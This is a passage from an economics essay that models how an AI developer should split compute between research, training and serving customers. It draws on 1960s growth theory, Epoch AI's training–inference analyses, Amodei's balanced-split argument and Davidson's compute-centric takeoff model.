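The results of research also age quickly. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading product for only about four months. Feldman found that a country needs capital-goods capacity even to keep consumption constant, and needs more of it the faster its equipment becomes obsolete. If 20% of capital becomes obsolete each year and a is 0.5, the capital-goods sector must receive 40% of new machines just to stay the same size. If it received 30%, it would shrink by 5% a year. If AI models lose their value at least as fast, much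 of a developer's research spending may go to keeping its present customers, and it could devote a large share of its compute to research and still grow slowly.

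## When to research and when to sell

In the Feldman–Mahalanobis model, a planner picks one investment share and keeps it. A developer can change its research share from month to month, so it also has to decide when to build capability and when to sell it. In the simplest version of this problem, the best plan is to spend all compute on research for some years and then all of it on serving users. Real labs do both at once, and adding realistic features to the simple version one at a time helps explain why.

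### Pricing research that earns nothing yet

Research earns nothing today, so a lab can't judge a unit of compute only by its immediate revenue. Optimal control deals with this by giving capability a shadow price, which here is the extra revenue the lab would earn between now and the end of its plan if it had one more unit of capability now.

At each moment, the lab should give an additional unit of compute to whichever use is worth more. Serving users is worth the revenue the unit would bring in, and research is worth the capability it would add, multiplied by the shadow price of capability.

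The shadow price depends on what the lab will do later, so the calculation starts at the end of the plan. Extra capability is worth nothing on the last day, because no time is left to sell it. A year earlier, it is worth one year of better sales. The Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues proved a general theorem for problems of this kind, called the maximum principle, and economists were applying it to national saving by the mid-1960s.

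### A lab with a fixed amount of compute

Suppose a lab has a fixed amount of compute, K, for T years and uses a fraction x of it for research. Its capability, A, is the revenue that one unit of compute earns in a year of serving. Research raises A in proportion to the compute it uses, at a rate θ:

increase in A per year = θ × x × K

revenue per year = A × (1 − x) × K

The lab wants to maximize total revenue over the T years, and a dollar in the last year counts as much as a dollar today.

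Research should come first. If the lab ever serves for a month and then does research for a month, it would earn more by swapping the two, since it would then be selling a better model. The best plan therefore has a single switch. A lab that starts with capability A₀ and does research for s years reaches A₀ + θKs, and it sells at that level for the remaining T − s years:

total revenue = K × (A₀ + θKs) × (T − s)

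Researching a little longer raises the revenue of every remaining year but gives up some sales now. The gain and the loss balance when θK(T − s) = A₀ + θKs, which gives

s = T/2 − A₀/(2θK)

With A₀ = 1, θK = 0.5 a year and T = 10, the switch comes at year 4. By then capability has tripled, and six years of sales bring in 18 times K. Serving users throughout would bring in 10 times K. A lab that had to keep the same research share for all ten years would do best at 30%, bringing in 12.25 times K, so being able to change the share is worth a lot here. The exact date matters less, because switching a year early or late reduces revenue by less than 3%.

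The lab should do no research if its plan is shorter than A₀/(θK), the time full-time research takes to double its starting capability. In the example, this is two years. For longer plans, the share of time spent on research rises toward half as the plan gets longer.

The shadow price gives the same date. Nobody uses the model before year 4, so an improvement made in year 1 and one made in year 3 are each worth six years of better sales.

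| Year | Revenue from one more unit serving users | Value of one more unit in research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |

The lab should serve users when A is greater than θ × q, where q is the shadow price of capability. Neither side depends on how much compute the lab already uses for each purpose, so if research is the better use for one chip, it is the better use for all of them. The result is a corner solution, in which the lab puts all its compute into one use.

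Discounting future revenue shortens the research period, but the lab should still put all its compute into one use at a time. If it values each year's revenue 10% less than the year before, it should switch from research to serving users at about year 3. At a discount rate of about 50%, it should never do research. A lab that discounts at 10% and has no end date should do research for eight years and then serve users permanently.

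### Diminishing returns

The all-or-nothing answer depends on the hundredth chip being as useful as the first. In practice, later chips are less useful, because researchers run their best experiments first and a lab has to cut prices to sell more. Suppose progress rises only with the square root of research compute, so that half the chips produce about 71% of the progress that all of them would. Or suppose revenue rises only with the square root of serving compute. The table gives the best research share in each case, with every other number unchanged.

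| Year | No diminishing returns | Diminishing returns to research | Diminishing returns to serving | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| 3 | 100% | 43% | 83% | 63% |
| 5 | 0% | 17% | 57% | 37% |
| 7 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| 9 | 0% | under 1% | 0% | 2% |

If only research has diminishing returns, the lab always does some research, because the first few chips are very productive there. It can still put all its compute into research, at least for the first year and a half. If only serving has diminishing returns, the lab always serves some users but can still stop research. If both do, the lab does some of each until the last day. When an extra unit of progress is worth twice as much to the lab as an extra unit of sales, and both activities have square-root returns, research should get four times as much compute as serving.

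The mix is gradual but not steady. The share still falls to zero, because the plan still has an end date.

Research also slows down as the easy ideas run out, but this kind of diminishing returns does not lead a lab to split its compute between research and selling. The standard economic model of innovation includes both this effect and the slowdown that occurs when too many people do research at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. In the ten-year example, if research runs at half its original speed once capability has doubled, the lab should switch to selling at about year 2.7 instead of year 4, but it should still switch all at once.

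Better models can also speed up research. If progress were proportional to capability, the switch in the example would come at year 8, which is probably too late. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by about 9%, and that progress would need a 15% increase per point to keep accelerating without extra inputs. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the effect has been growing.

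### Compute that grows anyway

When a lab's compute grows on its own, the one-switch rule applies to compute instead of time, so the lab should use roughly the first half of all the compute it will ever have for research. If compute doubles every year for ten years, about half of the total arrives in the final year, so the lab should do research through year 9 and sell only in year 10.

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their spending on compute threefold or fourfold a year, faster than in this example. By this rule, both companies should use almost none of their compute to serve users. They use more than that partly because no lab could sell a thousand times as much in its last year without cutting its price, so diminishing returns to serving matter more as compute grows.

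As compute grows, a lab can also do some research later with a smaller share of it. In a scenario where compute doubles every six months, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that a lab starting a year late could follow the same research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a study of competing labs by the economist Li Gan, assumes the same growth rate and square-root returns to research. At full speed, with half its compute in research, a lab takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Halving the research share adds only about four months, for a total of 22.1. If the assumed returns are right, a lab could serve many more users with a modest delay.

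### Compute bought with revenue

In the examples so far, the lab's revenue has no effect on how much compute it has. Suppose instead that the lab spends all its revenue on chips and wants the highest possible capability after five years. At its starting capability, it would earn enough to buy 50% more chips each year if it used every chip to serve users. The other numbers stay the same, and there are no diminishing returns of any kind.

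The lab's best plan is now to use one third of its compute for research and two thirds for serving users during the first four and a half years, then switch everything to research for the last six months. It finishes with a capability of 8, compared with 3.5 if it did only research from the start.

Splitting compute between serving users and research works best because each raises the return on the other. Revenue from serving users buys chips that speed up research, and research increases the revenue from each chip used for serving. On the best path, compute grows twice as fast in percentage terms as capability, and using one third of compute for research keeps them growing in that proportion. This share does not depend on how productive either use is. A lab with too few chips for its level of capability should first use all of them to serve users, and a lab with too many should first do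 only research, until chips and capability are in the right balance.

Outside investment raises the best research share. Suppose investors also supply chips, in amounts that do not depend on how the lab uses its compute. Compute should still grow twice as fast as capability, but investors now provide part of that growth. If they add chips as fast as the lab could by using all its compute to serve users, the best research share at that moment is two thirds rather than one third. This fits the direction of the published figures, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both put about half or more of their compute into research while investors covered much of the bill. It does not show that either company has chosen the right share.

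The example can't run much longer than five years. It sets no limit on the supply of chips or the number of customers, so with these numbers compute and capability would both become infinite in year 6. If chips are scarce and the lab already has money, as Anthropic did in early 2026, another dollar of sales buys little compute, which weakens the case for the steady mix.

### A rival who may arrive first

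Competition can push the research share either way. If there is a 10% chance each year that a rival releases something so much better that the lab's sales end, the effect is the same as discounting at 10%. The lab in the ten-year example should then start selling at about year 3.

If research makes the lab more likely to arrive first, the argument reverses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) traces models of research races in which firms continuously adjust their effort back to work by Reinganum in 1982 and by Harris and Vickers in 1987. Gan's paper on competing labs belongs to this tradition. In its model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Development also carries a risk of catastrophe, and each lab counts only its own part of that risk. Three competing labs take 18 months to reach the end, while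 a common rule serving their joint interest would extend this to 69 months.

Gan compares the safety gained by delay with each lab's reasons for hurrying. When labs put half their compute into research, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative risk measure by 0.083. Impatience and the part of the risk that labs don't count would justify forgoing a reduction of only about 0.0075. The prize for arriving first must account for the rest. However, Gan set the strength of the contest to make labs choose a 50% research share, so the model isn't evidence that competition causes a share of that size. The model also can't be used to determine when to start selling, because serving customers adds nothing to the labs' payoff.

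Rivals who catch up gradually have a different effect, and one that does produce a steady mix. Suppose the lab's capability loses a fraction δ of its value each year as others match it, and the lab discounts at a rate r. Over a long plan with fixed compute, the best research share settles at

δ ÷ (r + 2δ)

If both rates are 10%, the lab in the example should spend all its compute on research for about 1.8 years and then keep a third of it there. With fixed compute, the long-run research share cannot exceed one half, however fast models age, because the lab has less reason to build something that will soon lose its value. If compute also grows by 10% a year, the share rises to two thirds, and with growth of 20% or more the lab should go back to spending all its compute on research until near the end.

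### What growth economists found in the 1960s

Economists solved problems of this kind for whole countries, where the choice is between making machines and making consumer goods. Most earlier growth models assumed that people save a constant proportion of their income, as Srinivasan (1964) explains in *Optimal Savings in a Two-Sector Model of Growth*. Srinivasan instead derived saving from the goal of maximising the discounted sum of consumption per worker.

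In the same year, Hirofumi Uzawa published a more general solution, which he had circulated as a report, *Optimal Growth in a Two-Sector Model of Capital Accumulation* (Uzawa 1963). He compared two prices for a machine. The supply price is the amount of consumer goods given up to make it. The demand price is a shadow price, equal to what the machine will add to future consumption. A country should make only machines while the demand price is higher, only consumer goods while the supply price is higher, and both when the two are equal.

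A country with very little capital per worker should begin by making only machines, except for the consumer goods its people need to survive. Once capital per worker reaches a critical level, the country should make both machines and consumer goods and move gradually towards a permanent balance. A country with a great deal of capital should begin by making only consumer goods. The more heavily planners discount the future, the less capital per worker the country ends up with.

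A lab must pay its bills, much as the country in Uzawa's model must maintain a minimum level of consumption. Suppose the lab in the ten-year example has to use at least 20% of its compute to serve users throughout. It should put the other 80% into research until about year 4.4, slightly later than it would without the minimum, and its total revenue falls from 18K to about 17.1K. The minimum can matter much more for a poor country. Uzawa found that below a certain level of capital per worker, the country keeps getting poorer whatever it does, because making enough to live on leaves too few resources to replace its machines. A lab is in a similar position if its sales and investors cannot cover its costs.

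Shell's *Applications of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle to Economics* (1968) examines why some of these solutions jump and others do not. Its first model is an economy that makes a single good, with a planner who maximizes total discounted consumption. If the plan is long enough, a poor economy should save everything until it has a certain amount of capital per worker, then save a constant fraction of its income for most of the plan. Near the end, the economy should save nothing, unless the planner has promised to leave a lot of capital behind. The longer the plan, the larger the share of it spent in the steady middle phase. Economists call that phase a turnpike, because a fast road is worth joining for a long trip even if it is out of the way.

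The steady phase exists because each extra machine adds less output than the one before, while wear and a growing workforce keep reducing capital per worker. The lab whose capability ages has a similar middle phase. The fixed-compute lab has no such phase because nothing wears out and each improvement adds as much revenue as the last.

Shell traced the jumps between phases to the assumptions that the economy can turn consumption into investment at a constant rate and that extra consumption is worth the same however much people already have. Dropping either assumption makes the saving rate change smoothly, though in a two-sector economy this also requires the sectors to use different proportions of capital and labour. Diminishing returns likewise make a lab's division of compute change smoothly. Shell also mentions an unpublished note by Wahidul Haque that points out difficulties in Uzawa's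 analysis, and uses other techniques to avoid them.

Planning in poor countries was a recurring motive. Uzawa addressed underdeveloped countries directly, and Shell's reading list includes Stoleru (1965), *An optimal policy for economic growth*, which dealt with developing countries.

Weitzman (1971), in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, brought the method back to Feldman's economy, where machines cannot leave their sector. The best plan there starts by sending every new machine to whichever sector is too small. Once the proportions are right, the country divides its new machines in a constant ratio and grows at a constant rate for ever. When both sectors produce the same output per unit of capital, β, the permanent investment share is

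(β − ρ) ÷ (η × β)

where ρ is the discount rate and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Take the country from the previous section, with investment of 20, consumption of 80 and β = 0.5. If planners discount at 10% and η is 2, which means that doubling consumption cuts the value of one more unit to a quarter, the permanent share is 40%. All new machines should go to the capital-goods sector for about two years, and the 40% share applies from then on. If η is 1 the share is 80%, and the first phase lasts about five and a half years.

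If capital can move between sectors, the country can skip the first phase and go straight to the permanent share. Consumption then falls at once from 80 to 60. A lab whose chips can switch between research and serving can also go straight to its permanent share. Weitzman thought Feldman had exaggerated how fixed capital is, since railways carry building materials as easily as flour. Power and data-centre buildings can likewise support either research or serving, whichever chips are inside.

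All these solutions need a planner who knows the shadow price. Burmeister and Dobell (1972), in *Guidance and Optimal Control of Free-Market Economies*, argued that perfect markets could produce this price without a planner, because investors trading machines would push each machine's price to the present value of its future earnings. A lab's share price is a rough equivalent because it reflects what investors expect the lab's capability to earn. But investors see little of a lab's research, and even in perfect markets they would have to foresee the distant future correctly.

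### Papers about AI developers

Few economists have solved the timing problem for an AI company. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the full problem, in which a firm chooses how much compute to use for training, serving and research in each period. But the paper estimates only the part that doesn't involve timing, which is how to combine research compute and staff at the lowest cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a fixed stock of compute used only to run automated researchers, and leaves the division of compute among different uses to future work.

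*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models a firm that jointly chooses how much compute to spend on training and how many tokens to sell to maximise profit. It does not cover the best order of research and sales over the years. In Epoch AI's GATE model, a planner chooses investment and the split between training and inference over time, but for the whole economy rather than one company.

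Another paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models the lab most similar to the one in this section. The lab's growing compute is divided among capability research, customers and safety research, with diminishing returns to all three. A regulator chooses the division to reduce the risk of catastrophe, subject to limits on delay and on how much service customers lose. Capability research ends when the lab reaches a fixed level of capability, much like the switch in the ten-year example. Customers could then receive the half of compute that capability research had been using, raising their share from 45% to 95%.

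That jump happens only if the compute can serve customers. Gan cites a warning in Anthropic's share-sale filing that the company may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Compute built for training might be an example. The compute shares before the switch are also assumptions of the scenario, not the result of a lab's search for the most profitable plan.

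## The equal-split rule and the profit-maximising lab

In the examples so far, a lab could improve its answers only through research. It can also use more compute on each answer, for instance by having the model try a problem several times and keeping the best attempt. A lab can then reach the same quality with more training and less compute per answer, or with less training and more compute per answer. If one replaces the other at a steady rate, then at the rates researchers measured in 2023, the mix that uses the least total compute is close to half training and half answering.

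### How training and inference replace each other

The simplest way to reduce the compute needed to answer users is to train a smaller model on more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the model's size, measured as its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Producing one token takes about 2 × N operations, regardless of D. Shrinking a model makes it weaker, but more training text can make up for that.

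The usual benchmark is the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues. It gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute but doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) includes that compute and concludes that developers should train smaller models for longer once they expect to serve about as many tokens as they train on. Developers already use well over 20 tokens per parameter. Google trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 8 trillion tokens, or about 890 per parameter, according to Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*.

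Distillation also uses training compute to save inference compute, because the developer runs a large model so that a small one can learn from its answers. Pruning makes the same trade, as developers delete the parameters that matter least, retrain the rest and repeat. Deleting 20% of the remaining parameters in each round until a tenth of the model is left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

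Repeated sampling works the other way. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, at least one of ten independent tries succeeds 65% of the time. Real gains are smaller because a given model can't solve some problems at all. If it solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half never, its average is still 10%, but ten tries solve only 45% of them. The method also needs a way to recognise the right answer. Chains of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also use more inference to get better results from the same training.

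### The cheapest mix

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the rate at which training and inference compute can replace each other to find the mix that needs the least total compute. Suppose a lab has N tasks to perform, uses T operations to train its model and I operations on each task, and gets the same quality as long as T^a × I^b stays the same. The lab wants to reach that quality with the fewest total operations, T + N × I.

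If the lab raises T by 1%, it can cut I by about a/b percent. The extra training costs 1% of T, and the cheaper answers save a/b percent of N × I. While the saving is larger than the cost, the lab should train more. At the cheapest point the two are equal, so

T ÷ (N × I) = a ÷ b

Training compute should be to total inference compute as a is to b.

| Exchange that leaves quality unchanged | a : b | Training's share |
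|---|---|---|
| 10 times the training saves 10 times the inference | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 100 times the training saves 10 times the inference | 1 : 2 | 33% |
| 10 times the training saves about 32 times the inference | 3 : 2 | 60% |

In Epoch AI's example, a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If using ten times as much training compute lets the lab use a tenth of the inference compute at the same quality, it can move to 10 units of each, which cuts its total from 101 units to 20.

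The number of tasks does not affect the split. If use quadruples and a equals b, the lab should double its training compute and halve the compute it uses on each task. Total inference compute then doubles too, so the lab does four times the work with twice the compute. In Epoch AI's later version of the argument, the lab maximises output from a fixed stock of chips. The best split is the same, and doubling the chips quadruples output if training and inference compute trade off one for one. This gives large labs an advantage over small ones.

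Small departures from the best split waste little compute. With a one-for-one exchange, a lab that gives training 20% of its compute needs 25% more compute in total than a lab that splits evenly to reach the same quality, and at 10% it needs two thirds more. For this reason Epoch AI claims only that the amounts for training and serving should be comparable. One should be ten times the other only if the exchange rate is ten to one.

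A rough count of tokens fits the claim. Sam Altman once said OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use. Training a model therefore took about as much compute as serving 30 trillion tokens, close to the 36 trillion that users received.

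### The measured exchange rates

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, measured how far each technique can trade training compute against inference compute before the trade becomes unfavourable. The last column of the table applies the equal-split formula to their results.

| Technique | Exchange at the same quality | Training's share |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, longer training | 16 times the training for a fifth of the inference | 37% |
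| Pruning (largest model tested) | 5 times the training for a tenth of the inference | 59% |
| Tree search in a board game, weak play | 40 times the inference for a tenth of the training | 62% |
| Tree search, near-perfect play | 40 times the training for a thirteenth of the inference | 41% |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 28 times the inference for a tenth of the training | 59% |
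| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | a million times the inference for a thousandth of the training | 67% |

The shares run from about a third to two thirds. The last row is the weakest, because it extends a curve over twice the range of its data, and few tasks outside programming and formal mathematics have answers that are easy to check. The other rows use averages over a whole curve, but a lab should use the rate at its current point on the curve. Villalobos and Atkinson stopped counting an exchange once the rate was worse than six to one, so at the ends of their curves the formula would give training as little as 14% or as much as 86%.

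The first row also requires a lot of training text. A model a fifth of the size that uses 16 times the training compute must be trained on about 80 times as many tokens. Combining techniques helps less than one might expect, since overtraining and pruning both save compute by shrinking the model. Villalobos and Atkinson thought combinations could cut compute by two or three orders of magnitude at most.

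### What reasoning models changed

Chain of thought was the one technique that Villalobos and Atkinson could not measure, because at the time users either asked for written-out steps or didn't. It has since become central. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, and can think longer about harder problems. On tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. That figure leaves out the extra inference compute in each answer, so it is not an exchange rate between training and inference. Part of the gain remains when the models answer without thinking first, so some of it comes from better training.

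Villalobos and Atkinson also expected that the versions companies sold to the public would need little compute to run, and that more capable versions needing more compute would not be available at scale. This was partly wrong, since ordinary customers now use reasoning models.

Reasoning also takes training compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, if developers kept increasing reasoning training compute about tenfold every few months, as OpenAI did between o1 and its successor o3, it would match total training compute within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

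Forecasters disagreed about how reasoning models would change the split. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* describes one theory in which labs move their compute to serving users, and another in which they put most of it into training new reasoning models on the output of earlier ones. Anthropic's accounts show that serving customers took at most 27% of its compute in the first half of 2026, which is closer to the second theory, but they don't show how much of the rest went to this kind of training.

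Planning for heavy inference also changes which model a lab should train. Roberts and colleagues compared 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, giving each the same compute per answer. With one budget, a 37-million-parameter model gets about 27 tries at a problem, while the largest model gets one. The best small, overtrained models beat the best models trained by the Chinchilla rule on all eight tasks. On simple reasoning questions, the small models scored 58% and the Chinchilla models 18%. Overtrained models also did better on the three tasks for which the researchers fine-tuned them, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat smaller after fine-tuning.

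Frontier models are far larger than any of these. The scoring counts a problem as solved if any try is right, which assumes someone can identify the right one. The experiment also sets the training and inference budgets separately, so it shows how to use each budget well, but not how to divide compute between them.

### Where the rule stops working

Epoch AI thinks the equal-split rule is most likely to fail when a lab has already used every method of saving inference compute through more training. Further training then no longer reduces the compute needed per answer, and inference can take most of the total. Epoch AI also mentions that inference may need more memory bandwidth than training, and that compute bought later tends to be cheaper, which favours inference. The calculation depends on the lab knowing its demand in advance. A lab that expects a million tasks and gets ten million has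 undertrained its model and will use more compute than necessary on every answer.

The exchange rate between training and inference compute may also change as training proceeds. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) solves a simplified model in which some problems are intrinsically harder than others. The failure rate after k tries falls roughly as k^(−β), and training raises β up to a limit set by the hardest problems. At β = 0.5 a lab needs four times as many tries to halve its failures, and at β = 1 only twice as many. Levi concludes that a lab should train until β is near its limit and then put extra compute into more tries. Levi tested the theory in simulations, on image labels and on school-level mathematics problems, so it remains a hypothesis for frontier models.

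### Training is not all of R&D

In the equal-split formula, T is the compute used to train the model that customers use. Most R&D compute is used for other things, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of it at OpenAI in 2024. Much of the rest is used for experiments that look for better algorithms. The formula omits these experiments, although better algorithms change the tradeoff between training and inference compute for the current model and later ones.

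A lab that uses 20 units of compute for final training, 20 for inference and 60 for experiments follows the rule exactly, but its research share is 80%. OpenAI's research share of 49% to 60% in 2025 therefore doesn't confirm the rule, even though it is close to half.

A fairer test compares final training runs with inference. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on the final runs for about a year of releases, and $1.8 billion to $3.8 billion on inference in 2024. Training was therefore 12% to 22% of the combined total, well below half. Those shares would be optimal only if saving one order of magnitude of inference took between 3.6 and 7.5 orders of magnitude of training. Labs may face such a poor trade-off because they have already overtrained their models as far as is useful. Alternatively, T should include more than the final run. Running a large unreleased model to teach a smaller one helps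 make the smaller one cheap to serve, and counting it would bring the shares closer to an equal split.

### A developer that maximises profit

Epoch AI's rule takes model quality as given, whereas *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* lets the lab choose quality based on what customers will pay. The lab is the only seller and chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens t that it sells.

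Each customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them. Somebody who wants help with e-mails has a low threshold, and a law firm has a high one. As quality rises, more customers start buying, and a number called γ describes how quickly new ones become scarce. At γ = −1, each equal step in quality brings in equally many. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality does. The lab can charge more when quality is higher and must charge less to sell more tokens. Its profit is

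t × price − 6nd/E − 2nt/E

where E is the number of operations a dollar buys. The second term is the cost of training and the third is the cost of inference. Dividing one by the other shows that the lab spends 3d/t times as much on training as on inference, the same comparison as in the count of OpenAI's tokens.

The economic model also assumes that parameters and training tokens are useful only together, so extra text doesn't improve an AI model that is too small for it. This rules out overtraining, the main way of using more training compute in place of inference compute. The paper estimates that parameters and tokens can partly replace each other in real scaling data, and treats its assumption as a simplification.

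If compute is the limit, cheaper hardware leads the lab to train larger models on more text. The paper derives a ceiling on how fast training spending should grow, given that hardware efficiency improves 1.37-fold a year and algorithms threefold. The ceiling is about 4.1-fold a year at γ = 0. At γ = −1 the paper gives 7.6-fold, though its formula yields about 8.6. Actual training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the paper concludes that this growth maximises profit only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, meaning that demand rises almost in proportion to quality.

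That comparison has two offsetting errors. The ceilings are in dollars, but the fivefold figure counts operations. Because operations get cheaper, spending has grown only about 3.6-fold a year, which is below the ceiling even at γ = 0. The ceilings are also too high. When compute is cheap, training spending that meets the model's condition for maximum profit barely grows at γ = 0. With both errors corrected, fivefold growth in operations maximises profit at a γ of about −0.8, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

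The same condition implies that the split shifts from inference towards training as compute gets cheaper, because the lab's training text grows faster than its sales of tokens. Training spending approaches a fixed fraction of revenue, about a quarter at γ = −0.8 and at most 30%. The $500 million OpenAI spent on final training runs was about 14% of its 2024 revenue, which is within the limit, but its total R&D compute cost more than its revenue.

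The results reverse if the lab runs out of training text. The amount of text then fixes the best model size, so better hardware only makes the same training run cheaper. Training spending should fall as E rises and roughly quadruple when the supply of text doubles. If frontier labs are already in this position, their training compute is growing faster than the economic model implies it should.

All of these results depend on the lab having no competitors, training its model only once, and running no experiments. According to the paper, the answer would also change if AI systems sped up their own improvement.

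### Amodei's case for a balanced split

Dario Amodei defended a balanced split on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic planned to make a profit when it could put the money into research.

Amodei answered with an example that used invented round numbers. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half for research, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. Raising research to 70% would make its training run only 1.4 times as large. Returns to training are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of capability, so 1.4 times as much compute adds about half the gain of a doubling. He thought the extra $20 billion would be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He said that 50% was not exactly Anthropic's target, and that the best share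 would be well away from both 5% and 95%. He used "training" and "research" interchangeably, so his argument covers all R&D compute, unlike Epoch AI's rule.

Taking the $20 billion of compute from serving would cost the lab more than he implied. With his numbers, revenue falls by $60 billion and the profit becomes a loss of $10 billion. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a better model raises revenue per serving chip. Suppose each doubling of research compute raises revenue per chip by a fixed percentage.

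| Gain in revenue per serving chip when research compute doubles | Research share that maximises revenue |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 100% | 50% |

Amodei's range is easy to satisfy, because any gain above about 4% gives a share of more than 5%. A share of half needs a very strong response from customers, which logarithmic returns alone don't produce. If each doubling of research compute adds a fixed number of dollars per chip, the best share keeps falling as the lab grows, from about 13% when research compute is a thousand times the minimum for a saleable model to 7% when it is a million times the minimum. Amodei's argument therefore depends on the same condition as the profit model, that customers' willingness to pay keeps pace with quality.

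Amodei also said that demand determines the split more than the lab does. A lab buys compute in advance, and if customers want more than it expected, "research gets squeezed" and profits rise. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 only partly fit this. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter, but research used a larger share of its compute than a year earlier.

### Why rivals may push research higher

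Patel objected that Amodei was treating 50% as a constant. He argued that if AI progress is fast, a lab should put more than half of its compute into research and give up the profit. He added that a lab that stopped training new models would keep its profit margins for only about two months, until others had better models.

Amodei partly agreed, saying that companies would compete to raise their research budgets. But he expected only three or four large developers to survive, as in cloud computing, because entry is expensive. He cited the Cournot model, a standard account of markets with few sellers, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and prices stay above cost.

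Cournot's result concerns the margin on sales, and firms can still spend that margin on research. In Amodei's example, serving costs $50 billion and brings in $150 billion. If competition raises research spending from $50 billion to $100 billion, the lab makes no profit and research takes two thirds of its compute spending. Higher margins allow a larger research share. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast later in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of capacity, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million. At those figures, a lab could put 70% to 80% of its compute into research before its compute costs exceeded its revenue.

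Competition can lead labs to put more compute into research than is most profitable for them as a group. Suppose that if all labs double their research compute, each serving chip earns 41% more. A lab that doubles alone earns 2.8 times as much per chip, because it also takes customers from the others. The labs would earn the most as a group if each put 33% of its compute into research. Each lab on its own does best at 60%, but when all of them choose 60%, they earn about 20% less than they would at 33%. None can cut back alone without losing customers. Customers may still gain from better models, since the labs do 1.8 times as much research.

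Published accounts suggest that current sales alone don't explain how much compute goes to research, but they don't show how much is due to rivalry rather than other motives. In the calculation without rivals, Anthropic's research share of about 73% would be best only if doubling research compute multiplied the revenue from each serving chip by 6.5. More likely, Anthropic was trying to stay ahead of OpenAI and Google, it expected much larger sales later, or its investors had already paid for the chips.

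## Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked how fast AI would improve if the world kept increasing the share of its income spent on chips and the share of those chips used for training and research. The earlier models instead choose the split of compute that earns the most money or reaches a goal at the lowest cost. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the change profitably within a year, whether or not they do so.

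Davidson's median estimate for takeoff was about three years. Most of that speed comes from AI helping to improve AI, but some comes from developers using a larger share of existing chips for a single training run. In 2022 the largest run used a tiny part of the world's compute, so developers could make runs much bigger without waiting for more chips.

### The loop

The model assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI capable of all cognitive tasks with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms reduce that amount, so the model counts them as extra compute:

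effective compute in the largest run = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the run

The dollars depend on world output and two shares:

dollars spent on the run = world output × share spent on chips × share of the chips' compute used for the run

In Davidson's model, the effective compute in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. By default, a run of 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms is enough for 20% of tasks, and a run of 10^36 is enough for all of them. He calls this ten-thousandfold difference the effective FLOP gap.

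Automation then raises output. If AI does half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output even if AI only matches what people produced before. Running many more AIs raises output further, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. With Davidson's preferred setting, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by between 1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3, so automating half of all tasks multiplies it by two to eight.

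According to Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research, each combining capital, labour and effective compute. Richer economies buy more chips, hardware research increases the compute each dollar buys, and software research makes each operation more useful. The largest training run therefore grows, which automates more tasks and starts the loop again.

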